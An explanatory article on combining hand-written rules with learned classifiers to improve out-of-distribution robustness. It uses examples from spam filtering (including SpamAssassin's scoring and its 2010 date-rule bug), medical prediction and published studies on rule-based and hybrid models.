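# Combining hand-written rules with learned classifiers for out-of-distribution robustness

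## Rules, learned classifiers and unfamiliar data

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email. Most classifiers today are learned, meaning that an algorithm sets their parameters by fitting them to examples people have labelled. They tend to do well on data that resemble those examples but can do much worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from another source, period or population. A classifier is robust if it still performs well on OOD data. One proposed way to improve robustness is a hybrid system, in which explicit rules and a learned classifier both affect the final label. The hope is that rules based on human knowledge will still hold where patterns fitted to one sample fail.

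### A rule and a model for the same message

A rule is an if-then condition that a person can read. *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) uses 73 rules to sort text messages, one of which labels a message as spam if it contains the phrase "guaranteed gift". The rule gives no answer for most messages because they don't contain the phrase. A learned classifier, or "the model" for short, always gives an answer. A simple spam model counts the words in a message and multiplies each count by a weight. Training computes the weights from many labeled messages, so nobody has to choose them or look at them.

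Coverage is the share of inputs on which at least one rule fires. Rule precision is the share of those inputs that the rules label correctly. A rule set can be high on one and low on the other. The 73 rules for text messages covered 40% of them with 97.3% precision. Ten rules for spam comments on YouTube covered 87% with 78.6% precision, and they contradicted each other on 30% of the covered comments. Single rules cover much less than the whole set. In *WRENCH*, a benchmark by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) that pairs 22 datasets with rule sets, the average text-message rule fires on 0.72% of messages.

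Rules also produce wrong labels. People over-generalise when they turn one case into a rule, and the rule's wording rarely shows where it no longer holds. Awasthi and colleagues give the example of a rule that labels any product review containing "highly recommend" as positive. It mislabels a review from a customer who would highly recommend the phone if the service were not so poor.

### Reading the scores

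Accuracy, the share of inputs labelled correctly, is misleading when one class is rare. *A review of spam email detection* (Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) reports that spam makes up 16.6% of Ling-Spam, a public collection of emails from a linguistics mailing list. A filter that lets every email through would be right about 83% of the time on this collection but catch no spam.

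The F1 score deals with this by measuring only how well a model identifies the class of interest. Let P be the share of flagged messages that really are spam and R the share of all spam that the filter flags. Then F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and the useless filter scores 0. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers within each class, which gives the same filter 50%. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only the ranking, so a model with a good AUC can still make poor decisions if someone sets the cut-off badly.

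A rule set can score well on one measure and badly on another. When Awasthi and colleagues used only the text-message rules, combined by majority vote, the F1 was 48.4, against 89.0 for a classifier trained on just 69 labelled messages. The rules had a precision of 97.3%, but their F1 was presumably low because no rule fired on 60% of the messages. Rule-based models do sometimes outperform other classifiers. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) predicted deaths in intensive care with a weighted set of mined rules and reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, against 67.3% for a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees.

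### Overfitting and shortcuts

Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training sample that do not hold in new data. Suppose a few dozen spam messages in a training set happen to be signed "Brenda". A model that puts weight on the name will score very well in training but gain nothing from it on the next batch of mail from the same server.

A shortcut is harder to catch because it passes that test. It is a cue that predicts the label throughout the original source but has no lasting link to the label. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to chance accuracy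 when the arrangement changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Nothing in the training data favored shape, since location, shape and even the number of white pixels all separated the two classes.

The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to rely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Only a test set from an institution that supplied no training data could expose this.

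*UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated with a label *y* when P(y | a) differs from P(y) in the training data. Any useful cue, such as "guaranteed gift", also meets this condition, so the definition does not single out shortcuts. Judging whether a cue's link to the label will last takes information from outside the sample, which a person who knows the subject might have.

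### Unseen data and OOD data

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, distinguish ordinary learning, where the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), is the same in training and testing, from out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, where it differs. The usual experiment shuffles one dataset and holds part of it back for testing, and many studies do no further tests. The held-back data is unseen but in-distribution, so a good score on it is no evidence of performance on data from any other source.

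Jáñez-Martino and colleagues trained four simple spam filters on each of five email collections from 2000 to 2010. Every filter was more than 95% accurate on held-back mail from its training collection. They then tested each filter on the other four collections. The accuracy of one filter, trained on mail from a 2010 data-mining contest, dropped from 95.5% to 51.2% on Ling-Spam, far below what letting every message through would have achieved. It flagged 56% of the legitimate messages there as spam. The same filter was 93.9% accurate on a collection that, like its own, came from public forums. How far accuracy falls depends on the new data, so a single OOD score is weak evidence of how a filter will perform on the next source.

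### What can shift, and what a fixed rule survives

Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by splitting P(x, y) into factors and identifying which of them has changed (see, for example, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, 2021).

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. A fixed rule still correctly labels any message it labelled correctly before, and a rule that is right whenever it fires keeps its precision whatever the new mix of messages. A rule that is right only on average may lose precision, because the new mix may contain more of its exceptions. Rules can also lose coverage. If spammers write "fr33" for "free", a rule about "free" is still right when it fires, but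 it catches almost none of their messages.

Label shift changes how common each class is, but not what the messages within each class look like. In the collections of Jáñez-Martino and colleagues, spam makes up 66.6% of TREC07 and 16.6% of Ling-Spam. A hypothetical rule that fires on 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail has a precision of 0.20π / (0.20π + 0.01(1 − π)), where π is the share of spam. Its precision is about 98% at the TREC07 share and 80% at the Ling-Spam share, so it is wrong about eight times as often when it fires, even though neither the rule nor the language of spam has changed. Precision would be unaffected only if the rule never fired on legitimate mail.

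Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relationship between input and label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a changed threshold. If doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure, some patients whose blood pressure has not changed move into that category, and a rule that uses the old threshold misclassifies all of them.

Concept shift broke a hand-written spam rule on New Year's Day 2010. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, adds up points from many tests and marks a message as spam above a threshold. One test looked for any year from 2010 to 2099 in the date header, because such a date was "grossly in the future" (Apache SpamAssassin, *revamp DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX rules*, 2010). The rule was sensible in 2006, but in 2010 it began to match most of the world's mail and, according to *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (O'Shea, 2010), added up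 to 3.6 points to each message. One user on a CentOS mailing list (2010) posted a message that had scored 5.2 against a threshold of 5.0, with 3.4 of those points from the date rule. Another reported no false alarms, because the filter's learned component had lowered the scores.

In this anecdote, the learned part protected users from the rule, which is the opposite of the usual account. The repair was also quick, because administrators could switch the rule off by adding one line to a settings file, without new labelled data or retraining. A rule cannot adapt to concept shift by itself, but a person who notices the problem can often fix it in a minute.

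### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known case in this field involves a rule that held in the data but was dangerous to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the patient's features.

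The project also tried a method that learns readable rules from data. One of the rules it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death. This was true in the records, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients whose survival depended on staying. Testing on held-back records from the same hospitals could not have revealed the error, because asthmatics in those records had received the same care.

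The researchers reasoned that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern too, and that nobody could tell what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression for use on patients because, although that model had also learned the pattern, a person could find the asthma weight and change its sign.

This story is only partly a victory for rules, though people often tell it as one. The asthma rule came from an algorithm rather than a doctor. It was readable but wrong, and its readability helped only because someone with medical knowledge read it. Reading the rules also didn't catch everything. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract about the same work, the researchers say they believe the old network had similarly learned to treat chest pain and heart disease as signs of lower risk. Nobody noticed at the time because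 the rule learner had produced no rules about either condition.

### Where rules come from

Experts are the oldest source of rules. Gennatas and colleagues describe the expert systems of the 1960s to the early 1990s, for which specialists wrote if-then rules by hand. The work was slow, a task usually needed a very large number of rules, and the rule sets often stayed incomplete. Guidelines and reference ranges can save some of this work. Caruana and colleagues, for example, come close to stating a rule when they give 10 to 20 as the normal range for blood urea nitrogen and note that values above 30 may indicate kidney damage or heart failure.

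Rules are easier to get from annotators, who usually have a reason for each label and can write it down as a condition. Awasthi and colleagues did this for a task that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. One rule, written from the question "How do you throw a housewarming party?", labels questions that open with phrases like "how do" or "how can" as requests for a description. Writing 68 such rules took 90 minutes, and they covered 4,637 further questions, but with a precision of only 63.8%.

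An algorithm can mine rules from data for people to check. Gennatas and colleagues had clinicians rate the risk of the patients each mined rule described, then filtered the rules by how far the ratings differed from the data. Language models now do part of this work. In *MoRE-LLM* (2025), a language model edits and prunes mined rules and gives reasons that an expert can check. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), a language model drafts the rules from labelled examples. Its three authors judged a sample of 50 and accepted 87.3% on average, but they were judging their own system, and they still advise having a domain expert approve the rules when the stakes are high. In *Augmenting Intelligence* (2025), Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun combined mined and expert rules to predict which customers would leave a company. The mined rules described customers who stay, and four expert rules described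 reasons for leaving.

Calling something a "rule" can obscure whether a person wrote it or an algorithm derived it from data. For the census data in *WRENCH*, an algorithm generated the 83 rules from held-out records, as a stand-in for human knowledge. Such rules can inherit quirks of their source data, just as a model can.

### Rules at the decision stage

Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024), in *Synergizing Machine Learning & Symbolic Methods*, use "hybrid" for almost any combination of machine learning and explicit knowledge, and find that researchers widely use such knowledge as extra input to a model. Here, a system is hybrid only if its rules act when it decides the label of a new input, whether they vote alongside the model, overrule it or take over when the model's confidence is low.

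Other methods use rules only during training. In weak supervision, the subject of *WRENCH*, rules label raw data, and a model trained on those labels then makes predictions without the rules. Rules can also shape the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, by adding a penalty when the model departs from them. Krukrubo and colleagues use rules this way. In both cases, the rules affect predictions on new inputs only through the model's fitted parameters.

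Some systems use rules both in training and at prediction time. Awasthi and colleagues include their rules in the loss, then combine the rules' votes with the model's prediction on each new input. They report that adding the votes brings only slight gains over the model alone.

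## Ways to combine rules and a classifier at the point of decision

The combiner is the part of a hybrid that turns the outputs of the rules and the classifier into one label. A designer can write it by hand or train it on labelled data, though a trained combiner can overfit just as a classifier can. The five basic designs differ mainly in how much of the combiner is learned. In the formulas, x is an input, f is the learned classifier, and r_j(x) is 1 if rule j fires on x and 0 otherwise.

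### Rules first, model as fallback

In the simplest design, the rules label every input they cover, and the classifier labels the rest.

```
if any rule fires on x:
    return the label of the highest-ranked rule that fires
else:
    return the label from f(x)
```

NQG-T5, which translates questions into formal queries, tries a grammar first and falls back on a neural model. Ranking the rules matters because they can conflict. The ten rules for YouTube comments, for example, contradicted each other on 30% of the comments they covered. A majority vote among the rules that fire would also settle conflicts.

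If people write and rank the rules without looking at the training labels, training fits only the parameters of f. But developers often do look at the labels. If they drop rules that did badly on the training set, or sort the rest by their precision there, they are fitting the combiner by hand. This can also overfit, though a person makes far fewer such choices than a training algorithm does.

### What the rules add

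A short formula gives the gain of this design over the model alone. Let c be the coverage of the rules on the test data, p their precision there, and a the model's accuracy on those same covered inputs. Let a′ be the model's accuracy on the inputs that no rule covers. Then:

accuracy of the model alone = c × a + (1 − c) × a′

accuracy of the hybrid = c × p + (1 − c) × a′

gain = c × (p − a)

The term for uncovered inputs cancels because the same model labels them in both systems, so the rules help exactly when they are more accurate than the model on the inputs they cover. The term would not cancel if the designer retrained the fallback on uncovered inputs only.

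The model's overall accuracy can be misleading here because rules tend to cover easy inputs. Messages with a phrase like "guaranteed gift", for example, are easy for a word-counting model to classify too. A spam model that is 90% accurate overall might be 98% accurate on the messages the rules cover. Even the text-message rules, with their precision of 97.3%, would then make it slightly worse. The 68 rules for sorting questions had a precision of only 63.8%, so they would hurt any model with a higher accuracy than that on the questions they cover.

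The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the sign of the gain can change between familiar and unfamiliar data.

| Test data | c | p | a | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.4 points |
| New source, rules mostly hold | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 | +3.75 points |
| New source, rules decay | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −1.25 points |

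Suppose each test set has 10,000 inputs. On the in-distribution test set, the rules cover 4,000 inputs and label 3,800 of them correctly. The model would label 3,840 of them correctly, so the hybrid makes 40 more errors than the model alone. On the test set from the new source, the rules cover only 2,500 inputs but label 2,250 correctly. The model would label 1,875 correctly, so the hybrid makes 375 fewer errors. If the rules also become less accurate on the new source and label only 1,750 correctly, the hybrid makes 125 more errors than the model alone.

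A developer who tested only on home data would conclude that the rules were useless and remove them. That would be a mistake in the second case and sensible in the third, but the developer could not tell from the home data which case applied.

Under this formula, even perfect rules could add at most c × (1 − a), which is 6.25 points on the new source. If coverage there were 5% instead of 25%, the limit would be 1.25 points. Lower coverage alone only shrinks the gain towards zero, but lower precision can make it negative. Coverage is also easier to measure, because it only requires counting how often the rules fire on new data. Estimating p and a requires labelled inputs from the new source.

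### Model first, rules as a veto or repair

A designer can also run the model first and let the rules correct its label.

```
y = label from f(x)
if a rule fires that forbids y:
    return the label the rule puts in its place
else:
    return y
```

If the rules may overturn any label whenever they fire, this design gives the same final labels as putting the rules first, and so the same gain. The designs differ only when something restricts the rules. The formula still holds then, as long as c, p and a refer only to the inputs the rules may act on.

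A rule can be restricted to changing the classifier's decision in only one direction. For example, the hospitals in the pneumonia project could have kept the more accurate neural network and added one rule that no patient with asthma be sent home. The only mistakes this rule could have added were unnecessary admissions. It would not have corrected the network's suspected errors on chest pain and heart disease, because nobody had noticed them.

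Another restriction is based on confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its most probable label. The rules take over only when confidence is at or below a threshold t.

```
y, confidence = f(x)
if confidence > t:
    return y
else:
    return the label from the rules
```

With two classes, confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning that the labels it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. With a threshold of t = 0.6, the rules act only where the model is right 50% to 60% of the time, so fairly mediocre rules can improve on it. But the rules can't correct a confident mistake, and a model that relies on a shortcut may well be confident when the shortcut fails.

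The threshold is also a parameter. A designer can set it in advance, but choosing it based on results on labelled data is a form of fitting.

### The FOLD-R++ hybrid

In *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, Wielinga and Heyninck (2025) tested an override of this kind on five small datasets, four medical and one on the location of proteins in bacterial cells. They used a fixed threshold of 0.6, chosen in preliminary tests. They also tried a dynamic threshold, but it overfitted the training data.

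The FOLD-R++ algorithm learned the rules from the training data; no expert wrote them. It finds the condition that best separates positive from negative examples, adds further conditions, and then learns exceptions for the cases the rule gets wrong. These exceptions can have exceptions of their own. The conditions, cut-offs and exceptions are all fitted, so this hybrid can overfit in its rules as well as in its model and threshold.

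Some of the rules are sensible. One labels a patient as having chronic kidney disease if serum creatinine is above 1.2, which fits the medical view that high creatinine is a sign of poor kidney function. Others look like memorised training data. An exception for breast tumours applies only if clump thickness is not 7 and bland chromatin is not 5. Both are graded scales, and it's hard to see why a doctor would treat a thickness of 7 differently from both 6 and 8. A rule for the protein data excludes one protein by name. The researchers warn that heavy use of exceptions may overfit, and report that the rules changed between random splits of the data.

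They ran each combination of dataset and classifier ten times, each time with a new random split into 80% training and 20% test data. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for the rules alone and for two of the four classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) separates the classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between them.

| Dataset | Rules alone | SVM | SVM hybrid | Random forest | Random forest hybrid |
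|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 74.3 | 63.5 | 71.3 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Autism screening | 93.4 | 72.6 | 94.0 | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| Breast cancer | 94.4 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| Protein location | 95.2 | 57.1 | 87.5 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| Kidney disease | 62.0 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Across all 20 combinations, the override produced six statistically significant gains and two significant losses. Both losses were with random forests, on autism screening and breast cancer, where the forest was evidently better than the rules even on its low-confidence cases. A third classifier, k-nearest neighbours, takes a majority vote among the most similar training cases, and its accuracy never changed. The software used in the study defaults to five neighbours, so the majority always has at least 60% of the votes. Presumably the code counted exactly 60% as confident, so the rules never took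 over.

The large gains came from repairing poor models. On autism screening, the SVM had 72.6% accuracy and an F1 of 84.1, almost exactly what a classifier would get by giving everyone the same label if 72.6% of people had that label. For one person whose label the rules corrected, the SVM's confidence in its chosen label was 0.01, though with two labels it should be at least 0.5. The software estimates an SVM's probabilities in a separate step, so they can contradict its labels. In such cases, almost any other source of labels would have helped. A random forest without rules beat the SVM hybrid on all five datasets.

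In four of the six cases with significant gains, the hybrid was also no better than the rules alone. On the protein data, for instance, the rules were 95.2% accurate and the SVM hybrid 87.5%. The kidney data are the best evidence for the design. The rules alone were only 62.0% accurate on those data, but they raised the SVM's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.1% because the override used them only where the SVM's confidence was low.

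Every test set was a random part of the same dataset used to develop the rules, train the model and possibly choose the threshold, so none of these results are evidence about performance on OOD data.

### A weighted sum

The third design lets the rules and the model contribute to one total:

logit p = b + f(x) + Σ w_j r_j(x)

Here p is the probability of the positive class, such as spam, and logit p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant b sets the starting point, f(x) is the model's score on the log-odds scale, and w_j is the weight of rule j. A rule with a weight of 2 multiplies the odds of spam by e², or about 7.4, when it fires. If b is 0 and only this rule fires, it raises the model's probability from 10% to about 45%, or from 90% to about 98.5%.

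A rule with a positive weight changes the label only when the rest of the sum is below the threshold by no more than that weight. This limits the harm a bad rule can do, but it also limits how often a correct rule can fix a confident model's mistakes. A very large weight removes this limit, so the rule overrides the rest of the sum. Some systems replace the sum with probabilistic logic over several detectors, which can also represent how one condition affects another.

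Training may fit b, every w_j and the parameters of f together or in stages. A designer can also set some weights by hand and train the rest.

### How SpamAssassin adds up its evidence

SpamAssassin, the filter whose date rule misfired in 2010, is a long-running example of such a sum. Contributors write its tests by hand, and most are patterns that match text in a message's header or body. A test's score can be positive or negative. A test with no assigned score usually counts 1.0, and a score of 0 switches a test off. The manual, Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, describes the default threshold of 5.0 as "quite aggressive" and advises internet providers to use something like 8.0 or 10.0.

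The learned part is a Bayesian filter, which uses previously sorted mail to estimate the probability that a message is spam. Apache SpamAssassin's *23_bayes.cf* divides this probability into bands and treats each band as one more test, rather than adding the probability directly to the total. With network tests switched on (these look up senders and links in online blocklists, among other things), a probability below 1% subtracts 1.9 points, one between 80% and 95% adds 2.0, and one above 99% adds 3.5, with another 0.2 above 99.9%.

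The Bayesian filter can therefore contribute at most 3.7 points, or 4.0 with network tests off. Neither is enough to put a message over the default threshold without points from at least one other test.

Suppose a message triggers two rules, DEAR_FRIEND and MONEY_BACK. One version of Apache's *SpamAssassin score file* gives them 2.577 and 1.232 points when both the Bayesian filter and network tests are on, for a total of 3.809. If the Bayesian filter puts the probability of spam at 85%, the total rises to 5.809 and the message counts as spam, but if the probability is below 1%, the total falls to 1.909 and the message gets through.

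### Where the weights come from

People write SpamAssassin's tests, but an optimiser has set most of the scores. According to the header of the score file, the fit aims for about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages at the default threshold. Apache SpamAssassin describes the optimiser for releases after 3.0.0 as a single perceptron, a one-layer neural network, with a logistic activation, which amounts to fitting the weighted-sum formula by logistic regression. Early versions and the 3.3.0 release used a genetic algorithm, which varies a list of scores at random and keeps the best variants. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, the training data for version 3.1.0 were about a million messages that some 15 volunteers had sorted by hand.

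The optimiser fits the scores jointly, so the right score for one test depends on which others are present. Most tests have four scores, one for each combination of the Bayesian filter and network tests being on or off. MONEY_BACK is worth 2.910 points when both are off but only 0.601 when the Bayesian filter is on, presumably because that filter has learned the same phrases. According to an old Apache SpamAssassin page, adding a test could mean rebalancing all the scores, which took about four weeks at the time. The page contrasts this with a virus scanner, whose developers can add a signature without changing the others because signatures work independently.

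Apache SpamAssassin has since found ways to update faster. Its *Rules Project* said that "rules lose their effectiveness too quickly" to wait for the next software release. Putting the rules before the classifier avoids the rebalancing, since a new rule then changes decisions only on the inputs where it fires.

### Signs of overfitting in the scores

Apache SpamAssassin's *generate new scores for 3.3.0 release*, a developer discussion from 2009, reports the results of a trial fit on both training and held-back mail. The fitted scores wrongly flagged 0.035% of legitimate messages in the training mail and 0.07% in the held-back mail. The share of spam they missed barely changed, from 0.59% to 0.60%. The doubling of false positives rests on only 23 held-back messages, and the developer who ran the trial was new to the tool and wondered whether they had pushed it too far. Still, the result is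 consistent with overfitting in a combiner, and the held-back mail came from the same contributors as the training mail.

Results could be much worse on mail from elsewhere. One participant in the discussion pointed out three tests that did badly on Japanese mail, firing on 90%, 52% and 44% of one user's legitimate messages. The optimiser had given these tests rather high scores because the training mail contained too little Japanese for these errors to affect the scores much. Both the tests and their weights failed on the new population, but only the tests were easy to fix. The developers revised them within days, and the false positives for that user fell to zero.

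Another developer reported that scores swung "quite a bit" from week to week, probably because there were too few submitters and messages. The developers feared that the whole set of scores could become skewed if a few people took a week off, so they let the regular updates change only the scores of newer tests.

### Weights that people set by hand

SpamAssassin's developers don't let the optimiser set every weight. The clearest example is the Bayesian filter's scores. According to Apache SpamAssassin, messages with a high Bayesian probability usually trigger many other tests too, so the optimiser can lower the filter's scores without missing the spam. It could even give the 80% band more points than the 99% band. The developers later fixed these scores by hand and barred the optimiser from changing them. This probably helps the filter keep its influence over new kinds of spam that few hand-written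 tests match.

The reward for passing an SPF check is another hand-set score. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail. A message that passes the check gets only 0.001 points off because, according to a comment in a later version of Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*, spammers would probably start setting valid SPF records if the reward were larger. Fitting the score to past mail could not have taken this response into account, because the larger reward would itself cause it.

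Messages from trusted senders get a hand-set score of −100, and those from blocked senders get 100. No ordinary combination of tests can outweigh these scores, so they work as overrides within the sum.

The 2010 date rule shows how moderate weights limit the damage from a faulty rule. It added at most 3.6 points, so a legitimate message was marked as spam only if its other tests totaled at least 1.4 points. If SpamAssassin had let its rules decide first, the same error would have marked nearly all mail as spam.

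### A learned gate

A gate picks, for each input, whether the rules or the model decide. The confidence threshold is a simple gate with one parameter. A learned gate uses more information about the input:

g(x) = σ(d + v · z(x))

```
if g(x) > 0.5:
    return the label from the rules
else:
    return the label from f(x)
```

Here z(x) is a list of features, such as the text's length, which rules fired and the model's confidence. The weights v and the constant d are learned in training. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A softer version mixes the two probabilities, p = g(x) × p_rules + (1 − g(x)) × p_model. Hy-NLI, a system for determining whether one sentence follows from another, has a learned gate between a symbolic engine and a neural model.

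A perfect gate would be wrong only where the rules and the model are both wrong, so it could never do worse than either. A real gate has to learn from the cases where the two disagree, which can be scarce. Suppose the designer has 10,000 labelled examples that the model did not train on. Under the invented home figures used earlier, the rules cover 4,000 of them and get 200 wrong, and the model gets 160 of the same 4,000 wrong. With two classes, the rules and the model disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so the gate has at most 360 useful examples to learn from.

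In those examples, the model is right more often than the rules. A gate that finds no pattern in its features will therefore select the model every time. This loses nothing on the original source but gives up the full 3.75 points on the new source, where the rules would have been better.

The bias is worse if the designer trains the gate on the same examples as the model, because the model has already fitted those labels and will look more reliable than it is. Using held-out examples removes this error, but they still come from the training source. The gate therefore learns which component is better on that source and will apply the same choice to other data, where it may be wrong.

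The gate can also learn a shortcut from its features, even if the rules and the model have none. For example, if most of the legal texts in the training data are long and the rules work well on legal texts, the gate may learn to favor the rules on any long text.

Wielinga and Heyninck's dynamic threshold overfitted, even though it only determined when the model was confident enough. This is a reason for some caution about gates, but they give no figures for the threshold, and their datasets had at most 704 cases. A gate trained on plenty of varied data might do better.

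### Stacking

In stacking, the outputs of the rules and the model become the inputs to a second trained model, h:

p = h(f(x), r_1(x), …, r_m(x))

The second model needs honest examples of the first model's performance, so the usual procedure takes several steps:

```
split the training data into K parts
for each part:
    train f on the other K − 1 parts
    record f's output and the rules' outputs on this part
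train h on all the recorded outputs
train f again on all the training data
```

Training fits all the parameters of f and h, and the number in h depends on its form. If h is a logistic regression on f's log-odds and the rules, the result is a weighted sum. If h is a decision tree, it can learn something like "follow rule 3 unless the model's probability is above 0.9", which also makes it a gate. A tree can also learn how to treat particular combinations of rules, but ten rules can fire in 1,024 combinations, most of which may never occur in the training data.

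Rare rules are a problem even for a simple h. The average text-message rule covers 0.72% of messages, so in a training set of 69 messages it would fire about 0.5 times on average. That leaves almost no evidence for setting its weight. Since most training methods penalise large weights, the rule will probably end up with a weight near zero, which is one way a learned combiner can discard a good rule. A person who knows what the rule's phrase means can give it a high weight from the start.

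Stacking is also the hardest of the five designs to predict from its rules and classifier alone. Every rule runs on each new input, but its effect depends entirely on h, and it can even lower the score of the label it was written to support. Suppose a spam rule fires mostly on newsletters in the training data, which people labelled as legitimate. Training will give the rule a negative weight, and the hybrid will then treat real spam that fires the rule as less suspicious. Some designers prevent this by requiring the rules' weights to be zero or above.

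A method loosely related to stacking gives the classifier background knowledge instead of the rules' outputs. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga describe a system by Škrlj and colleagues (2021) that looks up the words of a text in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and adds their broader terms as features, so that "dog" might also count as "animal". With these features, neural classifiers improved significantly on six tasks with short texts. The broader terms could in principle help with unfamiliar vocabulary, because a word that never occurred in training may share a broader term with a word that did. But the classifier still learns from the training data how much weight to give each term.

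## Why rules might resist overfitting, and where the argument can fail

The argument that rules make a classifier more robust rests on four premises:

1. Training does not fit the rules to the sample, so they add little variance, which is the error that comes from the accidents of one particular sample.
2. The rules state relations that also hold in the new data.
3. The rules and the model make their mistakes on different inputs.
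4. The combiner gives the rules enough influence on the inputs where they are right and the model is wrong.

The best evidence that rules resist overfitting concerns their low variance. But a low-variance rule still fails when the relation it relies on no longer holds, and a correct rule doesn't help if the combiner gives it no weight.

### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, a review of research on simple decision strategies, split the error of a prediction method into three parts:

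total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance describe how a method behaves when it is fitted to many training samples of the same size from one source. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the fitted models. Variance is how far the individual models scatter around that average. Noise is randomness in the data that no method can predict.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 days. Higher-degree polynomials matched those 30 days more closely, but the error on other days fell only up to degree 4 and then rose. They repeated the exercise with an invented cubic temperature curve. A quadratic can never match a cubic, so it has bias, while a polynomial of degree 10 has none. The quadratic still predicted new days better, because the more flexible curve changed so much from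 sample to sample.

A rule whose author never saw the sample stays the same whatever the sample contains, so its variance is zero and all its avoidable error is bias. The sum above holds for squared error. For right-or-wrong labels the parts don't simply add up, but a fixed rule still has zero variance. A rule can have zero variance and still be inaccurate, such as one that calls every message legitimate.

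Experiments by Awasthi and colleagues show how much bias can reduce the accuracy of rules. They used very few labelled examples, a setting in which variance should reduce a learned classifier's accuracy most. With 68 labelled questions, the classifier was still 72.9% accurate, against 60.9% for a majority vote of the rules. With 100 labelled YouTube comments, the figures were 90.9% and 82.2%. The rules were more accurate only on the census data, by 80.1% to 79.4%, and there an algorithm had derived them from some 16,000 further records. The question classifier also benefited from taking its inputs from a language network already trained on a large amount of other text. Most text classifiers now benefit from similar training, which probably leaves less variance for rules to remove than when researchers first made this argument.

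### Equal weights and fitted weights

The classic evidence for leaving parameters unfitted comes from Dawes (1979), *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In an improper linear model, experts choose the predictors and decide whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but nobody computes the best weights. The simplest version puts all predictors on the same scale and weights them equally. Dawes compared this with ordinary regression, which fits the weights to data. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the outcomes.

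| Task | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, cases used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The drop from the last column to the one before it is overfitting. It is large for the two groups of students and absent for the psychiatric patients, the only group for which regression beat equal weights. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights. The patient sample had 78 cases per predictor and the Illinois sample had nine. The Oregon regression used half its sample for fitting, which left about 18.

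The exact weights mattered little. Dawes and a colleague also drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, using common sense only to set the direction of each predictor. On the Oregon students, these random models reached an average correlation of 0.39, about the same as regression. The useful knowledge was in the choice of predictors and their directions, which a person can supply without looking at any outcomes.

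Dawes's results support some kinds of rules better than others. He argues that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at integrating it. One of his examples is a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had practically no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict it. Writing a rule with one condition mostly requires choosing what to look at, but writing one with four conditions and an exception also requires integration, so Dawes's results are no reason to trust the more complex rule. His results do support a combiner with equal or hand-set weights when labelled data are scarce.

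### Heuristics that are fitted a little

Gigerenzer and Brighton report a larger comparison across 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Each task was to say which of two things scores higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Tallying, another name for Dawes's equal weighting, predicted new cases better on average than regression, although regression fitted the old cases more closely.

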